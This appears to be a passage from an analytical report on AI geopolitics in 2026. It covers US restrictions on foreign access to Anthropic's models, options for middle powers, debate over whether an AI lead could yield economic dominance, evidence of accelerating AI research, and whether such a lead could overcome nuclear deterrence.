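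Foreign users got the models back, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The administration also asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had reversed this by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Countries that depend on American AI also cannot check the rules that govern their access. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the government still had not published its framework for new models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing new models with foreign governments.

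### What the cut-off won Washington

At first, foreign governments could do little but complain and ask for exceptions. At that week's G7 summit in France, some delegates proposed to Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, that a few "trusted partners" should get access, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Patricia Miller's *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026) reports that the British government denied its prime minister had asked for one.

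France complained and also announced plans to use more French technology. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported President Macron saying that his country would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". On 16 June his prime minister announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he also said the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software firm Palantir with a French one. This was four days after the order, too soon to have chosen a new intelligence contractor, so the Palantir plan almost certainly predated it. Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed nobody but told reporters that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this".

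Washington does not seem to have asked these governments for anything in return for the models. The European Union was prepared for a request, since its spokesman volunteered that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Washington did get promises from Anthropic, which offered government testers expanded early access to new models, quick reports of ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. On the scale in the first section, the episode revealed dependence, but no state was coerced into a concession.

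It was also a mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Few foreign businesses had probably come to rely on what they lost. A country that had run its hospitals and tax offices on American models for five years would be in a far weaker position if it lost access to all of those models.

The order also harmed the United States. More than 170 technology executives protested that it endangered American leadership. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compared the harm to what American technology companies suffered in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance made foreign customers look for alternatives. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the leaks began. Saif Khan, another former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to lean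 towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

### How each power spreads its AI

In July 2025 the White House announced a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) sets out the conditions. At least 51 percent of the hardware by value must be American, the models must come from companies under American control, and sellers may not include any Chinese company or Chinese open-weight model. Chosen sellers get help with finance, export licences and dealing with foreign governments. A foreign "national champion" can supply a major component only as an exception and only in its own country, so Mistral could provide the models for a package sold in France but not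 for one sold in Brazil.

The programme has been slow. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, and in August it had still not announced which it would accept. GPPi warns that Washington could later refuse to sell a country its best chips unless the country also bought American models and software.

The United States has already used its control of advanced chips, which nobody else could supply in sufficient numbers, to get G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to break with China. This is probably the clearest concession that control of AI technology has won so far. After American officials pressed it in 2023, G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A year later the two governments announced a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to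 finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company.

Chinese companies mostly spread their AI by giving models away or charging very little to run them. Giving models away leaves Beijing with less leverage than selling access would, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. Beijing could still cut off buyers of services hosted in China, and those who download a model still need someone to keep publishing better ones. Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China* reported in August 2026 that Beijing was weighing its own restrictions on overseas access.

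Figures on adoption are patchy and measure different things. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in August 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that AFP reported. But programmers use OpenRouter to switch between models, so its traffic overstates the share of models that are cheap and easy to swap. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. By August, Alibaba's AI was the most downloaded in the world, according to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026), but downloads do not show how many people use a model or for what. None of these figures suggests that the United States or China is close to the 80 percent of the world that David Sacks said would count as victory.

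### When dependence becomes dangerous

In October 2026 three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a framework for deciding how much middle powers should worry. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sort possible futures by two variables. One is how fast the best AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Together they give four worlds:

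| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Dependence is most dangerous in the Chokepoint World scenario, where performance depends on huge amounts of compute, American laboratories stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. American models also become so useful for hacking and war that US security agencies want to keep them from foreigners. The United States would then have both a reason and the ability to restrict access, and the countries it shut out would have no alternative.

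An invented example shows why the premium matters. Suppose the best American models would raise a country's output by 10 percent, and a free Chinese model would raise it by 9. If Washington cut the country off, it would lose about 1 percent of its output, which a government might accept rather than change its laws. If the free model raised output by only 4 percent, the loss would be about 5.5 percent. If AI progressed quickly, that loss could also grow every year the country held out.

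At the end of 2026 progress is fast but the premium is still fairly small, since the best open-weight models trail by only a few months. That helps to explain why the June order did so little harm. But the premium may not stay small. The researchers point out that it is linked to the pace of progress, because progress that comes from ever more compute would favour whoever has the most. The premium also depends on Beijing, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. If China took the lead, it would have less reason to let them publish, and countries that now treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington would need protection from Beijing.

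### What middle powers can do

Winter-Levy and colleagues think finding a chokepoint in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the worst ones. The standard example is ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. So far, however, this chokepoint has mainly benefited the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones.

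The Dutch would find it much harder to use ASML against the United States. The company makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could hold up production. A cutoff would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, where many of ASML's customers are, and chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own until they needed parts or repairs. South Korea may have a better chokepoint, because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Nvidia needs new memory for every chip it sells, so a halt in deliveries would hurt within months. But South Korea relies on American troops, and Japan was in much the same position in 1986, when it led the world in memory chips and still gave way to American pressure.

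Another option is to align with one power, as the Emirates did. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends strategies that give countries more control over their own AI, but grants that alignment can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats or little technical capacity. Aligned states get advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, but have little room to manoeuvre if their patron's priorities change. In June, for example, the Emirates' investments did not exempt its citizens from a ban on all foreigners. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios afterwards that trusted partners should help to shape such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

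Kazakhstan has tried to stay on good terms with both China and the United States. It borders China and trades heavily with the Chinese, but it has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI models. In August 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) reported that Washington had drafted a letter to dozens of countries warning that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined Beijing's AI framework. According to the draft, "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

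Such an ultimatum could force governments to choose which documents they sign, but it would have much less effect on which AI they use. A country could stay out of Beijing's framework and still download Alibaba's models. Hedging is harder with chips, because Washington can license and count them and Huawei cannot yet supply them in quantity. Kazakhstan can bargain with its minerals, but many poorer countries have nothing that both powers want.

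Middle powers could also pool their resources and build a frontier model together. By Segal's figures, the combined AI computing performance of all countries other than the United States and China was two thirds of China's in May 2025, and Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones. A joint model is therefore conceivable, but dozens of governments and companies would have to give up chips that they already use for other things. Most of those chips are also American, so the United States could slow the project by blocking further sales. European countries pooled resources in a similar way to build the Galileo satellite navigation system, but it took about fifteen years from approval to reach roughly full service, and AI models, unlike satellite signals, can become obsolete within months.

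Most governments that want their own AI are working alone. According to Kerry, some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. A country with its own model can keep using AI if foreign suppliers cut it off, provided the model runs on chips the country already has. It can still fall behind, though, and Europe, which has less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure by the economist Clemens Fuest's count, would struggle to keep up. Most countries could insure themselves more cheaply by keeping a good open-weight model running on domestic servers and practising switching to it.

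*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete instead at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That could well bring larger gains than a mediocre national model, but a cut-off would do more damage to a country that had reorganised its economy around American AI.

### A bargain or vassalage?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, predicts in the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that countries without their own frontier models will by default bear all the risks of AI and get very little of the benefit. If the dominant power then wanted their land or a military base, they would have little economic leverage to refuse. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he proposes that the United States provide allies with software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to their chipmaking, critical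 minerals and advanced manufacturing. He thinks this offers a narrow path to a stable order, because each side would have something the other needed.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks middle powers should also trade their political support. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, he argues that the United States needs allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because it is uncertain whether it or China will develop superintelligence first. He says these allies should help the United States win and insist in return on continued access to frontier AI and new technology, including weapons.

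Davidson recognises that this plan could fail once the United States had superintelligence, because it might no longer need anyone's chips and could break its promise. He therefore suggests that at a late stage allies should demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would deal with the problem in theory, but Washington would have to agree beforehand and would have little reason to. An ally would also have to believe that it could destroy a nuclear superpower's most valuable assets and survive the response.

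Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, rejects the whole approach and calls such leverage vassalage. EuroStack calls on European governments and companies to buy European technology and pay to develop it, rather than seek a better place in an American system.

The United States still needs Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, and no European government has lost control of a whole area of policy because of AI, so "vassalage" is too strong a word for what exists now. But Caffarra is right that the bargain could turn into something worse. Allies would become more dependent on American AI each year, while the United States might build its own chip plants and need them less. Their leverage is greatest now, so a government that wants guaranteed access should ask for it before contributing anything. A copy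 of the model on servers in its own country would be firmer than a promise, although Washington would worry that China might steal the copy.

A Europe that bought only its own AI would also run a serious risk. If progress is fast and the premium grows, it could fall so far behind that it ended up depending on the Americans anyway, with less to offer them. Leicht and Davidson have the better argument in that case, but Caffarra's plan is safer if cheap models stay close to the best ones. European governments have so far done some of both, without bargaining hard. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica while Washington was still withholding Anthropic's newest models, and they got no public guarantee of access in return.

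## Could an AI lead grow into overwhelming economic superiority?

Washington's order of June 2026 did little damage abroad because other countries could get almost the same abilities elsewhere. An AI lead would threaten them far more if it made the leader's whole economy grow faster than theirs, year after year. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative, and he leaves aside the chance that other countries would go to war to prevent this.

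### How a lead could feed on itself

Davidson starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do all the work people do. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, and they would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers.

This loop alone would make growth fast but at a constant rate. If every robot built one more robot a year, the number of robots would double every year. Davidson combines this loop with the feedback loops that economies already have, such as richer countries doing more research, which makes them richer still. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before, which is called superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

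Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead keeps its relative size. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both economies grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century. Davidson replaces this with a hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The formula implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output. When an economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too, so the bigger of two economies always grows faster.

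The table applies the formula, with k set at 0.001, to two hypothetical economies with initial outputs of $30 trillion and $20 trillion. At first, they grow by 3 and 2 percent a year, respectively.

| Year | Larger economy ($ trillion) | Smaller economy ($ trillion) | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 63% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
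| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes in the last few years. If both economies ran short of energy or raw materials in year 20 and then grew at the same modest rate, the larger one would stay at 69 percent. The formula gives infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible. A real economy would have to leave this path before then, and the outcome depends on when. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could leave the rest far behind. He finds it plausible that technology will eventually allow output to double within weeks. The model also assumes that the two economies never trade or copy each other's technology, and he spends most of the essay on what happens without those assumptions.

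### Trade, missing machines and a bad precedent

Countries that trade freely share the gains from each other's growth, so Davidson accepts that the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could keep trading with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

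Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark alone. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used historical estimates show a much smaller rise, from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870. A comparable gain would take the United States to just over half. Britain's rise also took 170 years, and its share never went much above a tenth.

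China would have further to go, because it produces about 17 percent of world output and would have to grow almost fivefold relative to everyone else to reach half. Davidson thinks China might manage this if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out, which China is better placed to carry out. It already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The United States has an easier route because it and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and China has no such group of rich allies.

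No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson underrates this problem. He imagines that the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. Every country's output falls to a third, but the American share stays the same, and if output doubles every year or faster, it soon recovers. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a trade deal on American terms. But the damage might well be unequal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output could not make its own chip-printing machines, and its output fell to a third while everyone else's fell by half, each side would be left with 20 percent of the original world output. The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes more bluntly that no country can win economically from AI on its own. That is true of today's supply chains. Large numbers of AI engineers might rebuild the missing industries, but nobody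 knows how quickly.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could keep a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half its economy from breaking away. The argument about a single country is stronger than the one about ideology, since the United States has recently threatened Canada and Denmark, both democracies and allies, with tariffs.

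### Could the leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A follower can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI has been easy to copy so far. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better the more time it had to answer, and Davidson believes that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers. The best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind.

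Commercial motives would spread the technology further. In Davidson's example, an American company has AI that can design better robots, but most of the world's factories and most of the people who know how to run them are in other countries. The company earns the most by selling its AI's advice to German manufacturers, who build the robots in Germany. If several American companies compete for the business, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States by default, even if the country had a big lead in AI.

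To prevent this, Washington would have to ban sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss, and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending today's export controls on chips so that it outgrows authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same. Or a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the economy.

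A single company would find it easier to coordinate, but its physical capital would have to grow very fast. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would pass that in nine months only if its factories and robots doubled every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. He expected that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double, although he later added that faster growth was more plausible than he had thought.

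Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, replied to Davidson online that diffusion would be much weaker than this. People need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it. If the leader's economy were advancing 100 times as fast as today's, the product would be obsolete before they finished, and a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. He added that automated research would make secrets easier to keep. Once AI systems did the work, hardly any people would know the important ideas, so foreign spies would have almost nobody to recruit. He also thinks a company could prevent leaks by its AI systems more easily than leaks by thousands of employees.

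Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a product at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the followers' AI was nearly as good as the leader's, but he had been imagining that only the leader had superintelligence. They therefore disagree mostly about how far apart the best and second-best AI would be during the fastest growth, and about whether the leader would sell its best AI abroad. Kokotajlo is probably right that spying would become harder, but Davidson is also right that spies account for only a small part of the spread of technology. A leader that wanted to keep its technology to itself would have to forgo sales as well as stop spies.

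Diffusion would matter again if the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, because it would have nothing left to discover and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources.

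### Inventing a technology and using it

Earlier industrial revolutions partly support Davidson's doubts. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a new technology matters less than using it throughout the economy. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. The country that benefits most is the one with enough trained engineers and technicians to adapt the technology to ordinary businesses.

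Ding's best case is the late nineteenth century, when Germany dominated the new chemical industry but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He credits American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from one industry to another because the country trained many mechanical engineers. Japan in the 1980s resembled Germany. It led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies used computers in far more of the economy.

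Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, tells a similar story about Japan but gives a different reason. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones because manufacturers coordinated closely with their suppliers. The same coordination made it harder for new software companies to start, and from the early 1990s American productivity pulled ahead. Frey thinks that central control helps a country catch up but hinders it at the frontier, as it did in the Soviet Union, which the economist Paul Samuelson had expected to overtake the United States. Davidson's leader would need tight control over companies to block diffusion, and if Frey is right, that control could slow the inventions it is meant to protect.

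In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus calculated that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If an American company kept 2 percent of an invention's value and the other 98 percent went to countries in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States, with a quarter of world output, would get 26.5 percent of the total. It would be richer, but its position relative to other countries would barely improve.

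Nordhaus's 2 percent estimate covers a competitive economy in which companies wanted to sell to everyone. A monopoly, or a government that restricted foreign sales, could keep much more of the gains. Nordhaus measured how companies and their customers divided the gains. Most of those customers were American, so he did not show how much went to other countries.

Ding's theory has limits here too. It depends on a shortage of skilled people, which AGI could relieve by doing the engineers' work itself. It also explains how one country pulls ahead, so it gives reason to doubt that a country can win through invention, but not that it can achieve economic superiority. So far the United States leads in inventing AI but not in using it. Microsoft estimated that it ranked twenty-fourth in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and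 Singapore, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But that ranking doesn't distinguish minor uses, such as writing birthday cards, from economically important ones, such as running a factory.

### Has growth begun to accelerate?

If Davidson's feedback loop exists, it should appear in AI research before anywhere else, and in 2026 there are signs of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study. It is by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which Anthropic gave unusual access to its internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the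 increase, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody outside can check the conclusion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling in speed shows that scarce computing power has not cancelled out the extra labour, but it could still do so later. His theory of economic dominance depends more on whether progress keeps accelerating than on when AI research becomes fully automated. If everyone's research sped up once and then settled at a new pace, followers would still reach each advance a little after the leader, as they do now.

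The evidence from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is contradictory. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improving AI had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements rather than an interview, though it may already be out of date.

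Public models have improved very quickly at some kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. That time was about an hour in March 2025, has reached as much as 27 hours, and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Judgement has improved less. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Davidson's loop also needs robots that can build factories,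 and none of these tests measures that.

The effect is still hard to find in the wider economy. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had been rising for four or five years, but that generative AI was not the cause and its effects had hardly begun to appear. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 companies in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly. Both predate the best models of late 2026. Productivity figures also lag behind technology, often by many years, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool.

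We therefore have to rely on forecasts. The most relevant collection is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president. The "Great Divergence" is the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the council asks whether AI will cause a second one. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, followed by China and then the European Union. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion for Chinese ones, although the Chinese state also spends heavily. The council does not settle whether these leads will turn into a lasting gap in growth.

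The forecasts the council lists differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to raise American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, while economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the gain at 20 to 45 percent. The council says that investment in AI raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, but this does not rule out the lowest forecasts. Six months at that rate adds only about 0.65 percent, and the money went into building data centres, so the figure is weak evidence of what companies will gain by using them.

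Even if the highest of these ten-year forecasts came true, the United States would not gain economic dominance. If AI raised American output by 45 percent and did nothing for any other country, the American share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent. For comparison, the council cites an estimate that earlier information technology raised American GDP by about 14 percent.

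The council leaves AGI out of its analysis, but it mentions a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson that considers AI able to do every human task. Hanson calculated that such AI would make the economy grow by 45 percent a year, doubling it in less than two years. Davidson's argument requires growth of about that speed. If the United States grew at that rate while everyone else grew at 3 percent, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years and 99 percent in about seventeen. But if the others adopted the same technology two years after the United States and then grew as fast, the American share would settle at about 40 percent. With a delay of six months, it would settle at 28 percent. So even if Hanson is right about growth, the American share depends heavily on how soon other countries adopt the technology, unless growth keeps accelerating as Davidson expects.

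### Richer than before, but far behind

The smaller economy in the table almost triples in 33 years, but its share of the two countries' combined output falls from 40 percent to 2 percent. Its people could have better medicine, cheaper energy and shorter working weeks than ever before. Would their country be subordinated?

Relative economic size alone does not decide whether one country can subordinate another. Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the United States', yet Canada still sets nearly all its own taxes. Japan regained control of its tariff in 1911, when its output per person was still less than a third of Britain's, by Maddison's estimates. But Japan had been able to buy the technology it lacked, whereas an AI leader that blocked the spread of its technology would not sell it.

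A leader that hoarded its technology would also give up some of its leverage, because other countries cannot suffer from losing what they never received. It would gain more control by selling services without revealing how they work. For example, it could let foreign hospitals and power companies use its AI over the internet while keeping the models at home. Its customers would grow richer but could lose much of the gain overnight, while the lost sales would barely hurt the leader. This would be an extreme form of Hirschman's influence effect. A dependent government might give way on taxes, alliances or its own AI research for as long as the service lasted, and that would be subordination even if its people were better off than ever.

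A government that refused the services would keep more control over its policy, but its economy would grow more slowly, and the leader's would still be far larger. In year 33 of the example, the leader could spend an amount equal to the smaller country's entire output on weapons, using only 2 percent of its own output.

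## Could an AI lead overcome a nuclear-armed rival?

Spending on that scale would overwhelm almost any conventional army, but it might give the leader little control over a country that could destroy its cities. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. To subordinate a nuclear-armed rival by force, a leader in AI would have to take away the rival's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

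### The Gulf War comparison

Bostrom wrote that an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage if the technology improved fast enough. Aschenbrenner turned this into a forecast about the United States and China. He expects AI to automate AI research, which would widen a lead of months into a huge gap in capability, and then to automate the design and manufacture of weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". One of his reasons is that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival could fire.

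Aschenbrenner's historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. About 300 coalition soldiers died, against perhaps tens of thousands of Iraqis. The coalition had better technology, but not unimaginably better, with guided bombs, superior sensors and early stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

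The war is good evidence that a moderate technological lead can win conventional battles. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi missile, and a great many survived. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile launchers, over open desert and with almost complete control of the sky. A later study for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Iraq kept firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war. The coalition also stopped once it had freed Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

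### What disarming a nuclear power would involve

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined AI's effect on nuclear deterrence in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to remove a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links between the weapons and the leaders who control them, or shoot down the missiles after launch, though it would probably need to do all three.

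Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, radar hardly penetrates the sea, and ocean noise masks the little sound they make. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI could combine data from many sensors and pick out signals that people miss, but the defender could add decoys and jam the sensors.

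Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at searching through such data. Russia and China could respond with cheap measures such as dummy launchers, netting over roads and faster trucks, none of which would require AI as good as the attacker's.

Disrupting a nuclear power's command system is difficult because it has many built-in backups. The American system alone has more than 150 parts. Even if an attacker killed a country's leaders, that country's forces might still retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

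Any missiles the rival launched would be very hard to stop. Defences would have less than half an hour to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads would be hidden among decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

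If China led in AI, its task would be at least as hard. The United States has no mobile launchers, but it keeps several submarines at sea with direct access to two oceans, and each can carry dozens of warheads. China would have to find all the submarines at the same time.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

If a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 100th power.

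| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attack that was 99 percent effective against each warhead would therefore fail to disarm the country more often than not. If the first strike were 95 percent effective against each warhead, interceptors that stopped 90 percent of the rest would raise the chance of complete success from 0.6 percent to 61 percent. But larger arsenals are harder to eliminate. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, by outside estimates, and even an attack that was 99.9 percent effective against each one would have only a 55 percent chance of destroying them all.

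In reality, many warheads would survive or be destroyed together. Suppose the 100 warheads are on five submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine. It would then destroy all 100 warheads 77 percent of the time, far more often than in the table. But if it missed even one submarine, at least 20 warheads would survive, enough to destroy many cities. A single mistake could also ruin the whole attack. If there is a 10 percent chance that the target learns of the plan and launches first, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however good its weapons are.

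The attacker would not know the true probabilities either, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real target. If its experts thought the chance of success per warhead was equally likely to be 95 or 99.9 percent, the chance of success against all 100 warheads would be about 46 percent.

Some strategists argue that an attack need not be perfect, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way. A desperate government might accept such losses, but a government with a big lead in AI would not be desperate, because it could keep growing richer and stronger without risking any cities.

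### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Stanford political scientist James Fearon sets out the sceptics' case in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He argues that a country without advanced AI would have many ways to keep its nuclear deterrent. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, hide weapons in new places, or deliver them by routes that missile defences do not cover. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers on their airfields, so even a heavily policed state can fail to detect weapons brought in this way.

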